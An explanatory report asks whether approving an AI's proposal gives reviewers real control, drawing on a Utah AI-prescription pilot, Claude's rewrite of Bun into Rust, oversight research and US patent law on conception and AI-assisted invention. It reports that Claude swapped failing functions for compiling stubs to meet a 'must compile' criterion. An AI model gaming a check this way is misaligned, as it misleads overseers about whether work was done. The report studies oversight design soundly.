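# Does verifying an AI's proposal give a human real control over the result?

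## What it means to check an AI's proposal

In human review of AI proposals, an AI system produces a plan, design, proof, program or decision, and a person accepts it, refuses it or sends it back. In a current pilot in Utah, for example, an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, and for the first 100 patients two physicians must each approve every prescription before it reaches the patient, as ABC News reported in *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

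Lawmakers rely on arrangements like this one. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that many now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. The question is when reviewers have those means and when their approval is a formality.

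In this report, the *proposal* is whatever the AI system puts forward for a human to accept or refuse. The *proposer* is the person or system that produces it, usually an AI. The *reviewer* is the human who evaluates it, before or after it takes effect.

### The steps of review

Any arrangement of this kind has five steps:

1. Someone sets a goal.
2. Something produces one or more candidates for meeting it.
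3. Someone checks the candidates against a criterion.
4. Someone accepts a candidate, refuses it or sends it back.
5. The result takes effect.

People carry out these steps in very different ways, as in the Utah pilot and a software project from May 2026. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and now works at the AI company Anthropic. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days.

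| Step | Acne prescriptions, first 100 patients | Translation of Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A patient asks for acne treatment | Sumner wants the same program in Rust |
| Candidates | The AI system drafts a prescription from a questionnaire and a face scan | Dozens of copies of Claude write code in parallel |
| Check | Two physicians review every prescription | A suite of automatic tests runs, and other copies of Claude look for faults |
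| Accept or refuse | The same two physicians decide | Sumner decides |
| Effect | The patient receives the prescription | Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, runs on the new version |

"A human checked it" can mean that a person examined the thing itself, or that a person accepted it on the strength of some other examination. In Utah, the people who accept a prescription have also examined it. Sumner, however, accepted code that he had mostly not read. At its peak, Claude produced about 1,300 lines a minute, too fast for anyone to follow. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old language should map onto the new one, read over the resulting guide, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. He then watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. The new version is now in use, and the programmer Willison (2026) found it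 in his own copy of Claude Code. But Liu (2026), a software developer, objected that no human had read all of the new code.

A human's check can also come after the result takes effect. In the second stage of the Utah pilot, which covers up to 500 patients, the system will issue prescriptions directly and a physician will review every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician will review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation, so nobody will check the result for most patients. According to ABC News, the conditions for moving from one stage to the next include 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. Utah had already used the same progression for another company's AI, which renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce defended that pilot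 in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), after 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about it.

The state also acts as a reviewer, at a level above the individual prescriptions. Nolla Health proposed its own safety protocol, and the state accepted it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds the company to that protocol for twelve months and states that Utah does not endorse the technology. The state can do more than accept or reject what the company proposes, because the office's director may also propose amendments, which take effect once all parties sign.

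### Generation, verification and the criterion

*Generation* is producing a candidate answer or plan. *Verification* is finding out whether a candidate meets a criterion. Being able to do one does not imply being able to do the other. For example, a computer program can check every step of a mathematical proof that it could not have found.

The *criterion* is the standard the check applies, and it may differ from what the reviewer wants. Early on, Sumner asked Claude to get all the parts of the new program to compile, meaning the computer could turn them into something runnable without errors. Claude replaced functions with errors with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but do none of the work. The code met the criterion but was useless. Sumner noticed and added a rule telling the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. A few hours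 later, the problem had stopped.

The gap between what a check measures and what people want is usually harder to see than that. Bun's test suite makes about a million separate checks, but Liu argues that it covers only known behaviour on known paths. Passing it is weak evidence about how the program behaves under heavy load or when many things happen at once. The 95% agreement target in Utah has a similar limit. It measures whether physicians agree with the system, and if each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription, it allows five disagreements. Patients want their skin to clear up without side effects. For a condition as well understood as acne, physicians' agreement is probably decent evidence of that outcome, but it doesn't measure it directly.

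The description "verified" is therefore incomplete until someone names the criterion. Accepting a proposal is a separate act from verifying it. A physician could find that a prescription meets every written rule and still refuse it because something about the patient makes the rules a poor guide.

### Control and oversight

Writers on AI often use *control* and *oversight* interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how people use the two words in management, engineering and AI policy, and proposed a way to distinguish them. They begin with research on company boards, which draws on an older definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In that research, oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

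On their account, control of AI consists of operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures, such as hard limits on what the system can do or a requirement that a person approve each output. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance. It includes audits, accident reports, appeals and legal liability, which detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones.

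Oversight can prevent a failure only if someone also has control. Manheim and Homewood class red-teaming as oversight, even though it happens before a system's release. Testers attack the system to find its weaknesses, but fixing them takes some form of control.

On this scheme the Utah pilot begins as control and turns into oversight. Manheim and Homewood suggest a crude measure that gives some idea of how much the change matters. Multiply the share of cases that someone looks at (coverage) by the chance that a look finds a fault (detection) and the chance that someone then puts it right (remediation). Suppose, purely for illustration, that physicians spot 80% of bad prescriptions and correct every one they spot:

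- with every case under review, 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- with a 10% sample, 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08

The second figure is too pessimistic for the pilot's third stage, because physicians will also see every case with a side effect. But they can correct those cases only after the patient has been harmed.

It is hard to separate oversight from control by timing, as Manheim and Homewood partly acknowledge. They describe an automated factory line with a human inspector who rejects faulty goods. We can describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or as a human control within a single system that includes the line. The factory is the same either way, although Manheim and Homewood think the choice of description can affect how managers run it.

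Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two human roles by what happens if the human does nothing. If no output can take effect without the human, the human is a "gate". If the output goes ahead by default and the human can step in to change it, the human is a "switch". The two physicians in the first stage of the Utah pilot are gates. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for people in the switch position who have the preparation and the real capacity to intervene. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without exercising judgment, is part of the process but does not oversee it. Manheim and Homewood would classify a required approval as control, so the two papers classify the same person differently. More importantly, they agree that occupying the position is not enough.

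Here, *oversight* means watching and evaluating a system's work with the authority to correct or stop it, before or after the result takes effect. This is close to the broad sense in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which is supervision by at least one person who typically has authority to influence the system. *Control* means the ability to make the result match what one wants across the situations likely to arise. These definitions keep Manheim and Homewood's distinction between oversight and control but don't use timing to tell them apart, because if approving a proposal in advance were control by definition, the question of whether it gives the reviewer control would already be settled.

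Oversight in this sense can be good or bad, and Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports four conditions an effective overseer must meet: causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (roughly, understanding what is going on), self-control, and fitting intentions, including a willingness to do the job attentively. The right to refuse an AI's proposal gives the overseer at most causal power.

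People tend to lose epistemic access when the work is long or difficult. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people judge work that is too long or difficult for them to judge unaided. Sumner's use of Claude to review Claude is at least related to these methods. The reviewing copies received the changed code without the reasoning behind it and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they found that code which compiled cleanly and looked plausible would have released the same piece of memory twice. Liu calls this arrangement a closed loop, but it is unclear what a purely human alternative would have looked like. Manheim and Homewood think that real-time human oversight of AI-written changes to complex software is not meaningful, since even the developers often do not understand what a change will affect. They point to automatic tests and formal guarantees as the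 available checks.

### Who is in charge?

One intuition is that whoever gives final approval is in charge. In the first stage of the Utah pilot, nothing reaches a patient without the physicians' approval, so they must have approved any bad prescription that does. Similarly, people hold an editor responsible for what a newspaper prints, even though the editor didn't write it. The power to refuse can also matter when nobody uses it. Baum and Laux point out that when a person watches a system closely and doesn't intervene, the output is the same as it would have been without them, but they would have stopped a defective one. And if a proposer needs approval, the reviewer's standards may shape its proposals before any are refused.

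The opposite intuition is that whoever writes the options is in charge, because a reviewer can only accept what is proposed. If the best treatment for a patient is never proposed, the reviewer can't obtain it by refusing other treatments. The patient gets the *fallback*, meaning whatever happens when the reviewer says no, which might be a wait for a dermatologist or no treatment at all. The proposer may also supply most of what the reviewer knows about the case. Baum and Laux hold that effective oversight requires judgment at least partly independent of the system, and a reviewer who sees a case only through the system's summary has little basis for such judgment. At the extreme, Manheim and Homewood describe a "veneer" of human oversight, in which people's job is to approve a decision that a computer has already made, in a process that nobody designed to respect their judgment.

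A person can shape the options an AI proposes without writing them. Claude wrote the Rust version of Bun, but Sumner decided that it should follow the old code closely, barred certain commands, and had the instructions changed when he disliked the results. Baum and Laux treat setting bounds in advance as a separate kind of influence, one that acts on the range of possible decisions rather than on any single decision. People with either intuition could therefore say that Sumner was in charge, though for different reasons. They would disagree about a reviewer who had done none of this and only approved or rejected the result at the end.

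US patent law has long dealt with a similar disagreement. It separates conception, roughly having the complete idea of an invention, from reduction to practice, roughly making the invention and showing that it works, and only conception makes someone an inventor. Lawyers are already trying to apply this distinction to AI. Kim and Block (2026), in *The Hidden Trap in AI Innovation*, imagine a laboratory platform that proposes experiments, runs them, reads the results and eventually finds an enzyme mutation that boosts activity twenty-fold. The law firm Sterne Kessler, in *When AI Is the Inventor, the Patent Problem Starts Before Filing*, uses the same example and adds that the only human involved pressed "start" and reviewed the answer at the end. In that case there may be no inventor, and so no patent. Mondaq's *When AI Generates the Idea* describes a less clear case, in which an engineer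 identifies a problem, sees the value of an AI's solution and tells a team to build it, and may still count as the inventor. However, patent law allocates credit, while a physician reviewing prescriptions must be able to keep bad ones away from patients, so the comparison should be tested before anyone relies on it.

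## How patent law separates conceiving an invention from testing it

The distinction that lawyers now apply to AI-assisted inventions comes from disputes between people. The best-known dispute concerns AZT, a drug for HIV infection on which Burroughs Wellcome held six US patents. In 1991 the company sued Barr, a generic drug maker that wanted to sell its own version, and it later sued Novopharm on similar grounds. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had been the first to show that AZT was active against the human virus. Both defendants argued that the patents should have named NIH scientists as inventors too.

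Under US law, each joint inventor may use a patented invention without the others' permission, and the NIH had licensed whatever rights it had to Barr. If the NIH scientists were joint inventors, Barr could sell the drug. Novopharm, which had no licence, argued that the patents were invalid because they did not name the NIH scientists. In *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, ruled that the NIH scientists were not inventors on five of the six patents and sent the sixth back to the trial court.

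### The mouse viruses and the coded sample

In mid-1984 scientists discovered that a retrovirus, now called HIV, causes AIDS. Burroughs Wellcome began looking for compounds that might work against it, but the company could not test them on live HIV, so it used two retroviruses that infect mice. At the NIH, Samuel Broder's group had a test that used live HIV and a unique line of human T-cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys. That autumn Broder agreed to test compounds that the company would send under code names. Events then moved quickly:

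- 29 October 1984: Janet Rideout of Burroughs Wellcome picks AZT and several other compounds for the mouse-virus screens. Her colleague Martha St. Clair runs the screens and finds that AZT is active against both viruses at low concentrations.
- 5 December 1984: Rideout, St. Clair and three colleagues meet to discuss patenting AZT as a treatment for AIDS.
- 4 February 1985: The company sends the NIH a sample of AZT under the name "Compound S". In the covering letter, Sandra Lehrman reports the earlier results and suggests concentrations to try.
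- 6 February 1985: The company has a draft of a British patent application.
- Mid-February 1985: Hiroaka Mitsuya of the NIH tests Compound S and finds it active against HIV.
- 20 February 1985: Broder telephones Lehrman with the result.
- 16 March 1985: The company files the British application. It files in the United States on 17 September.

The case depended on whether Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had conceived the invention before the telephone call on 20 February. The company said that they had finished inventing by 6 February, the date of the draft. Barr and Novopharm said that the company had only a hope until the call. They argued that mouse viruses were a poor guide to HIV, and that in such an uncertain field nobody has conceived an invention until they have some reason to expect it to work.

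In *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina rejected this as a matter of law. He refused to hear evidence about how well the mouse screens predicted activity against HIV and ended the trial after three weeks, though the parties had expected it to last at least six more.

The Federal Circuit agreed with him on five patents, mainly because of what the draft contained. It named a compound whose structure and preparation chemists already knew, gave its use as treating HIV infection, and described how to make it into a medicine, what doses to use and how to give it to a patient. The doses matched those the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later approved. Barr and Novopharm conceded that a skilled person could have followed the draft. The remaining step was to find out whether the treatment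 worked, which patent law counts as reduction to practice.

### Why rare skill did not make the testers inventors

The NIH test was not routine. Broder and Mitsuya used a cell line that they had patented themselves, and the appeal judges accepted that very few other people could have interpreted the results. The trial judge had called the two scientists a "pair of hands", the usual phrase for technicians who carry out someone else's instructions. The appeal judges reached the same result as the trial judge, but they rejected that description because Lehrman had suggested some concentrations but had hardly controlled the work.

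The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (1995), which advised the Supreme Court not to take the case, explains their reason most simply. If the company's scientists had a complete conception by 6 February, nothing anyone did later could have contributed to it, however skilled the work. The government was arguing against its own agency. Some years earlier, after a congressional hearing about the price of AZT, the NIH had concluded that its scientists were joint inventors, and its licence entitled it to royalties from Barr.

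Being indispensable doesn't make a tester an inventor either. Burroughs Wellcome could not test AZT on the human virus without help. But the NIH scientists who tested it received coded compounds, and other people had selected those compounds and written down their intended use. The court did allow that a person whose contribution is experimental can be a joint inventor if the experiments help the group arrive at the definite idea.

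### The test for conception

The judges defined conception as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". In practice this comes to four things:

1. The inventor has a particular solution to the problem. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. Finding a drug for AIDS is a goal, and screening compounds against mouse viruses is a plan. Giving AZT to people with HIV in stated doses is a solution.
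2. The idea is complete enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. For a new chemical compound, the inventor must know both its structure and a way to make it.
3. Other evidence supports the inventor's word, preferably a document from the time. Conception happens in the mind, so the draft of 6 February was not itself the conception. It was evidence that the company's scientists had the idea by then.
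4. The inventor need not know that the invention will work, or even have good grounds to expect it.

The last of these is the least intuitive, and the Department of Justice's brief traces it through older cases. In 1888, the Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent even though he had not yet transmitted clearly intelligible speech when he applied for it. In *Applegate v. Scherer* (1964), a chemical company suggested one of its compounds to a federal agency looking for a way to control sea lampreys. The agency tested the compound, found that it worked, and claimed the invention. The court sided with the company. The judges reasoned that if an inventor had to know that an idea worked, nobody could safely give an idea to someone else to test, because a successful tester would take the reward.

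In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), the court went further. Moffett, a scientist at one company, selected 69 compounds for another company to test as antiperspirants. That company's scientists found that one was highly effective. Moffett had no idea beforehand that this compound would stand out from the other 68, but the court held that he was the sole inventor. His reasons for putting it on the list did not matter, because he had already formed a definite idea of using it as an antiperspirant.

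Barr told the Supreme Court that a rule like this would let companies claim any number of compounds as cures for any number of diseases. The Department of Justice thought that unrealistic, because an inventor must describe the invention well enough for others to practise it, put it into practice promptly, and still show that it is new, useful and not obvious. These requirements do limit inventors, but mostly by making a patent harder to get. They don't change who gets the credit when one person lists candidates and another finds the good one. The Department also thought the rule was practical, because inventors tend to leave records of their ideas, such as notebooks and draft applications, but few record how confident they were. A company that dislikes the risk of sharing credit can settle the matter with its testers by contract before work begins.

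### The sixth patent and Judge Lourie's dissent

The sixth patent covered the use of AZT to raise T-cell counts in people with HIV. Broder and another NIH scientist, Robert Yarchoan, had run the first study in patients, and on 23 July 1985 Broder told Lehrman that the treatment could have this effect. The record contained no earlier statement from the company's scientists that they thought it would.

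This did not trouble the trial judge, who found that a rise in T-cells was an "obvious" result of stopping the virus. The Federal Circuit replied that obviousness was the wrong question, because the inventors must have had the idea themselves, even if other people could have thought of it.

The evidence on that point was mixed. The company's draft application described how HIV destroys T-cells, and the draft plan for the patient study included monitoring T-cell counts, which suggests that the company's scientists expected the counts to recover. But Broder testified that before the study nobody knew whether T-cells could recover at all. An earlier drug, suramin, had shown some activity against HIV, apparently without restoring T-cells, so researchers might have expected AZT to stop the decline without reversing it. The parties also disputed whether NIH scientists had helped write the study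 plan. If they had, the plan would be weaker evidence of what the company's scientists had thought on their own. Because the trial judge had ended the case early, the appeal judges had to draw every reasonable inference in favour of Barr and Novopharm. They sent the sixth patent back without deciding who had invented it.

Judge Lourie agreed about the five patents but dissented on this one. He wrote that a doctor cannot treat HIV with AZT without also raising the patient's T-cell count. He compared separating the two to treating the use of aspirin for pain and the activation of aspirin's pain-relieving mechanism as different inventions. In his view, the rise in T-cells belonged to whoever conceived the treatment, even if NIH scientists were the first to observe or describe it. He also thought the majority had contradicted itself by holding that inventors need not expect success, then relying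 on evidence that researchers would not have expected the T-cell count to rise.

The contradiction is less clear than Lourie suggests. Having an idea without expecting it to work is different from never having had the idea, and evidence about what experts expected is slightly relevant to both. His other point seems stronger, because it is odd to give separate credit for an effect that always follows from the treatment. The majority answered that nobody had asked it to decide whether the sixth patent covered the same invention as the others, so it had to assume the inventions were different. If so, a person who observes an unforeseen effect during a test may have supplied the idea for a new invention, while a person who confirms a foreseen effect has not.

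Although he joined the majority on the five patents, Lourie also disagreed with its claim that later experiments, especially failures, can show that an idea was never complete. He thought this confused an idea with the evidence for it. In his view, someone who conceives an invention on Monday has still conceived it even if it fails on Friday.

### When the experiment supplies the idea

Courts recognise an exception when nobody could have had the complete idea before doing the experiment. Lawyers call it simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. The person who does the experiment and understands the result conceives the invention and shows that it works at the same moment.

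An early example is *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), in which rival inventors claimed the use of two known compounds as insecticides. For one of the compounds, both sides learned only from successful tests which insects it would kill and how to apply it. The suggestion that a chemical might kill insects was too vague to count as an invention.

The clearest modern cases concern genes. *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991) was about purified DNA that encodes erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. One scientist claimed to have conceived the invention when he devised a strategy for finding the gene, before he knew its sequence. The Federal Circuit disagreed, reasoning that conceiving a chemical compound such as DNA requires knowing its structure, which nobody knew until researchers had isolated and characterised the gene. The failure of others who had tried the strategy also counted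 against him.

In *Fiers v. Revel* (1993), the court applied the same rule to DNA for another human protein, beta-interferon. Under this rule, an inventor must be able to define a compound by something other than what it does. The law professor Seymore recounts in a 2025 article in the *Washington University Law Review* that the court feared people would otherwise apply for patents before they could describe their inventions. Patent law exists to promote disclosure "of inventions, not of research plans".

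Barr and Novopharm understandably relied on these cases, since drug research is also unpredictable and in both sets of cases an experiment gave people knowledge they badly wanted. But nobody could have written down the DNA sequence before the experiments in *Amgen*, while Burroughs Wellcome had written down the whole treatment before Mitsuya's test and did not know whether it would work. The Federal Circuit concluded that an unpredictable field does not delay conception unless the idea itself was incomplete.

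The Department of Justice treated the exception mostly as a way to solve a problem of evidence. When someone works by trial and error, it is hard to say on which day the idea became fixed, and a successful experiment may be the only reliable sign. The Department added that an earlier patent court had described the exception as rarely applied and had limited it to disputes between people working independently. That court would not apply it where one party had given the idea to another to test. The exception is therefore of limited use to most testers, who usually test someone else's idea.

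Recognising the value of something that already exists is not enough either. In *In re Beineke* (2012), Walter Beineke sought patents on two white oak trees, each more than a century old, that he had found growing in a yard. He had noticed that they were unusually good for timber. The Federal Circuit refused the patents because he had played no part in creating the trees. Plant patents have their own statute, which since 1954 has covered some newly found seedlings, so the case is only indirect evidence about conception in general. It is still consistent with the case of the scientists who isolated the erythropoietin gene. They also found something that already existed in nature, but they produced it in a purified form that nobody had been able to describe.

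### CRISPR and the difference between doubt and an unfinished idea

A more recent dispute, over the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, centred on the rule that inventors need not know their invention will work. In CRISPR-Cas9, a piece of RNA guides a protein called Cas9 to a chosen place in a DNA molecule, and the protein cuts the DNA there. The University of California, the University of Vienna and Emmanuelle Charpentier were on one side, and the Broad Institute, MIT and Harvard were on the other. Both sides claimed a version of the tool that uses a single piece of guide RNA and works in eukaryotic cells, which are cells with a nucleus, such as those of animals and plants.

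The two sides had filed under an older law that gave the patent to whoever invented first. Broad had the system working in eukaryotic cells by 5 October 2012. The California side did not, but it could still win by proving that it had conceived the invention earlier and worked diligently to put it into practice. It cited a notebook entry of 1 March 2012 with a sketch of the components and the label "target DNA in mammalian cell".

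In 2022 the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the US patent office, ruled for Broad, relying heavily on messages in which the California scientists doubted whether their experiments were working. On 12 May 2025, in *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc* (2025), the Federal Circuit set that ruling aside because the Board had confused conception with reduction to practice. According to the Board's *Decision on Priority* (2026), the court held that an inventor needs more than a general hope that the invention will work but need not be certain, and that the inventors' doubts matter only if they led to changes in the idea itself. The court told the Board to consider three things it had neglected: whether a person of ordinary skill could have finished the job, whether other laboratories had succeeded, and whether the California scientists had described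 or used routine methods.

Sherkow (2025), in *A Bare Hope of a Result*, calls the court's decision self-contradictory and in tension with the doctrine of conception. Two parts of the decision at least fit together awkwardly. The court reopened the question of conception but upheld a finding that the California side's patent applications of May and October 2012 did not show a skilled reader that its scientists possessed a system that worked in eukaryotic cells. Both results can stand because the legal tests are separate, but the tests are hard to keep apart when the same missing details matter to both.

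The Patent Trial and Appeal Board ruled for Broad again on 26 March 2026. The California side had presented two witnesses who said that adapting the system to eukaryotic cells took only routine techniques, and had shown that several other laboratories did it within months of its June 2012 announcement. The Board gave this evidence little weight, partly because those laboratories were better equipped or more expert than an ordinarily skilled researcher. Some of them had also lengthened the guide RNA. The California side's own collaborators had failed with zebrafish and worms in the summer of 2012, and one of the California inventors wrote that July that the worm experiments had "too many parameters to optimize".

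The California side replied that one laboratory, led by Jin-Soo Kim, had succeeded with its guide RNA and no extension. It also said that by 28 May 2012 it had built nearly the same DNA constructs that later worked. These are good points. The Board's answer depends heavily on who counts as ordinarily skilled, and the Board itself said that neither side had explained which researchers that group included. According to Knobbe Martens' *One Battle After Another*, the Board concluded that the California inventors had no definite and permanent idea at the dates they claimed, because they kept making substantive changes to the system.

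The Board's *Judgment* (2026) refused the California side's claims in 14 patent applications. Morrison Foerster's *The PTAB Reaffirms Priority Decision for CRISPR IP* explains that a separate argument that Broad had got the idea from the California side also failed, because it too required proof that the California side had conceived the invention first. Tesfaye, in *PTAB Reaffirms Broad’s Priority in CRISPR-Cas9 Interference*, reports that the California side filed a notice of appeal in May 2026. Related disputes involving two other claimants, ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich, were still on hold in April. Wilson Sonsini's *PTAB Again Rules in Favor of Broad in CRISPR-Cas9 Patent Dispute* (2026) says that settling ownership could take several more years.

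Contests of this kind are becoming rare. For applications under the current law, which took effect in 2013, the filing date decides between rivals who invented independently. Conception still determines who counts as an inventor.

The CRISPR case also shows how much testing can matter under a rule that officially puts it after conception. To decide whether the idea was complete in March 2012, the Board looked at laboratory work from July and August, even though nobody had to believe in March that the system would work. Lourie objected to this use of later experiments in 1994. A tribunal probably could not do without it, since a notebook sketch rarely shows how much work remains. The drawback is that if two people made the same sketch on the same day, a tribunal might find that one had conceived the invention and the other had not, depending on how their experiments went.

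### Seymore's criticism

Seymore calls the two-step account of invention itself a "legal fiction" and a myth. In that account, a person first forms a complete mental picture of an invention and then builds or describes it. This works for a dinner fork, since an engineer can imagine one with five tines in full detail before anyone makes it. But chemists often have to run a reaction to find out what it produces. Nylon, Teflon and SuperGlue all came from chance discoveries.

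In Seymore's main example, a DuPont chemist puts two substances in a furnace to see what happens and gets a crystal harder than diamond. A chemist at 3M independently predicts the same crystal, plans the same reaction and succeeds. Both ran the same reaction, but on the traditional account only the 3M chemist invented the crystal. Courts can still treat the DuPont chemist as an inventor under the doctrine of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice, which Seymore regards as a second fiction that makes up for the first. Even then, the invention dates only from the day the chemist works out what the crystal is. Under the older law, this delay could prevent someone from getting a patent. If an inventor made a new material by accident on 30 May 2011 and identified it on 2 June, a journal article describing the same material on 1 June would block the patent, even though the inventor had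 made it first.

Seymore proposes presuming that the inventor is whoever first makes the invention, or first describes it well enough for a skilled person to make it. The presumption would fail if that person only worked under someone else's close direction or took the idea from someone else. This would often shift credit towards the people who do the lab work. If a professor gives a student a recipe for a new compound and the student makes it work, the professor is currently the sole inventor. Under Seymore's proposal, they would be joint inventors if the student used real skill and judgment.

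It is less clear that the proposal would have changed the AZT case. Burroughs Wellcome had described the treatment in enough detail for others to use it, which would count as making it. Broder and Mitsuya used great skill, but they tested a compound on cells in a laboratory, while the patents covered medicines and the treatment of patients. Seymore's reasoning on T-cells is close to Lourie's. He says a doctor who notices that aspirin thins the blood has invented nothing, because aspirin already had that effect on everyone who took it.

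Seymore's criticism is persuasive for chance discoveries, where the mental picture comes last. It is less persuasive against the result in *Burroughs Wellcome*, where the company had a complete picture on paper before the test. In another of his examples, a student works out a new compound and how to make it, then takes the plan to the professor, who says "Go try it." The student is the sole inventor under current law, and presumably would be under Seymore's proposal as well.

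## How patent and copyright law treat people who check or choose AI output

If an AI system had worked out the compound in Seymore's last example, the professor who said "Go try it" would be the only human involved. The system could not be the inventor, because the Federal Circuit ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be one. Stephen Thaler had applied for two patents, naming DABUS, an AI system he developed, as the inventor. The judges relied on the patent statute, which defines an inventor as an "individual". They did not decide whether people can patent what they invent with an AI system's help. The US Patent and Trademark Office addressed that question in its first guidance on AI-assisted inventions, USPTO (2024).

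### The 2024 guidance

The patent office issued the guidance to show examiners how to apply existing law. It never had the force of law, and the office has since withdrawn it, but it is still the most detailed official account of which human contributions count when an AI system does much of the work.

The office accepted that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor. It did not conclude that the system's user inherits the credit. Instead, the user had to make a "significant contribution" of their own. To decide what was significant, the office borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about joint inventors. Under the three *Pannu* factors, each person must:

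1. contribute in some significant way to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention
3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

A person who fails to meet any one of these requirements is not an inventor. The patent office read the words "or reduction to practice" as referring only to the exception for cases where an experiment supplies the idea, though the words seem to let people qualify by testing an invention.

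Courts had used *Pannu* to decide which people deserved credit for an invention. The patent office extended it to one person working with an AI system. At least one human had to have contributed significantly to each claim, meaning each numbered statement that defines what the patent covers.

The office added five guiding principles:

1. Using an AI system does not stop a person from being an inventor.
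2. Recognising a problem or having a general goal is not conception, so someone who merely gives an AI system a problem may not be an inventor. Someone who constructs a prompt to draw out a particular solution to a specific problem might be.
3. Making an invention work is not enough by itself. Someone who merely recognises an AI's output as an invention is "not necessarily" an inventor either, particularly if its properties and usefulness would be apparent to anyone of ordinary skill. Someone who changes the output significantly may be, and so, in certain situations, may someone who runs a successful experiment with it.
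4. A person who designs or trains an AI system to solve a specific problem may be an inventor of what it produces.
5. Owning or overseeing an AI system does not make a person an inventor of what it produces, even if the person has "intellectual domination" over it.

The third principle is the most relevant to reviewers. At least one inventor must recognise and appreciate the invention, because courts do not treat an accidental creation that nobody noticed as a conception. But recognition alone does not make someone an inventor. The principle's wording leaves some room for a person who sees value in an output that other experts would have passed over, though the office did not say whether that person would qualify as an inventor.

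Under the fifth principle, supervising an AI system is different from supplying the content of what it makes. A person could watch the system constantly, with full authority to stop it, and still have no claim to the resulting invention.

### The transaxle example

The office published two worked examples with the guidance. The simpler one has five scenarios about a transaxle, the unit that combines the gearbox and axle of a remote-control car. Three of the office's officials, Kim, Kumar and Sked, presented the first three scenarios in *Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2024), and the law professor McCrackin worked through all five in *P"Ai"TENTS* (2024).

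Ruth and Morgan are engineers at a toy company. They ask an AI system called Puerto5 to "create an original design for a transaxle for a model car" and to provide a schematic and a description.

1. **Reviewing the design.** Puerto5 produces a design with a two-part casing and a removable transmission. Ruth and Morgan look it over and agree that it should work. They are not inventors. Their prompt only restated the problem, and they recognised a good answer without contributing to it.
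2. **Building it.** Morgan follows the schematic exactly and makes the casing from steel. They are still not inventors, because building the design is only reduction to practice and steel is a common choice.
3. **Changing it.** They ask for alternatives, and Puerto5 suggests a casing that splits horizontally instead of vertically. When they try to build it, they find that it needs modifying. They experiment, lengthen the casing and move the split into its upper third, and Morgan designs a clip to hold the transmission. They are inventors of the new design.
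4. **Asking for help with the new design.** Morgan describes it to Puerto5 and asks for manufacturing suggestions. Puerto5 suggests milling the casing from aluminium. Ruth and Morgan are inventors of the aluminium version too, because it includes everything they had already contributed.
5. **Building the AI system.** Maverick led the creation and training of Puerto5 without knowing of any particular problem with transaxles. Maverick is not an inventor.

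In the first scenario, two qualified people examine a proposal and correctly approve it, much as the two physicians do in Utah. The reasoning does not depend on how carefully they looked. A week of calculations confirming the design would presumably have left them in the same position, because it would have added nothing to the design.

Ruth and Morgan become inventors when Puerto5's design proves faulty and they have to change it to make it work. If it had worked the first time, building it with the same diligence would not have made them inventors. Whether a reviewer counts as an inventor therefore depends partly on the quality of the AI's proposal, and under these rules fewer reviewers would qualify as AI systems improve.

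The office's other example concerned a drug for prostate cancer. IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor of…* (2024) describes a professor, Marisa, who uses a model that scores compounds from 0 to 1 for how strongly they should bind to a target protein. She picks the top six for laboratory work. The best one has unwanted effects, so she and a colleague alter its structure, and they are the inventors of the altered compound. The example doesn't settle whether choosing alone would have been enough to make her an inventor, and picking the top six compounds from a ranked list doesn't take much judgment.

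In a variation, Marisa and an AI expert build a new model that generates compounds with the properties a drug needs to succeed in the clinic. Both are inventors of the compound they select, although the model generated it. They earn credit because, before the model generated anything, they built it for this problem, whereas Maverick built a general one.

IPKat expected nearly any valuable AI-assisted invention to involve enough human work to qualify. That was reasonable for the systems of mid-2024, which it described as needing creative prompts and considerable human skill to put their output into practice. The assumption is weaker now, and the self-running laboratory that Kim and Block imagine would need neither the prompts nor the skill.

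### The 2025 guidance

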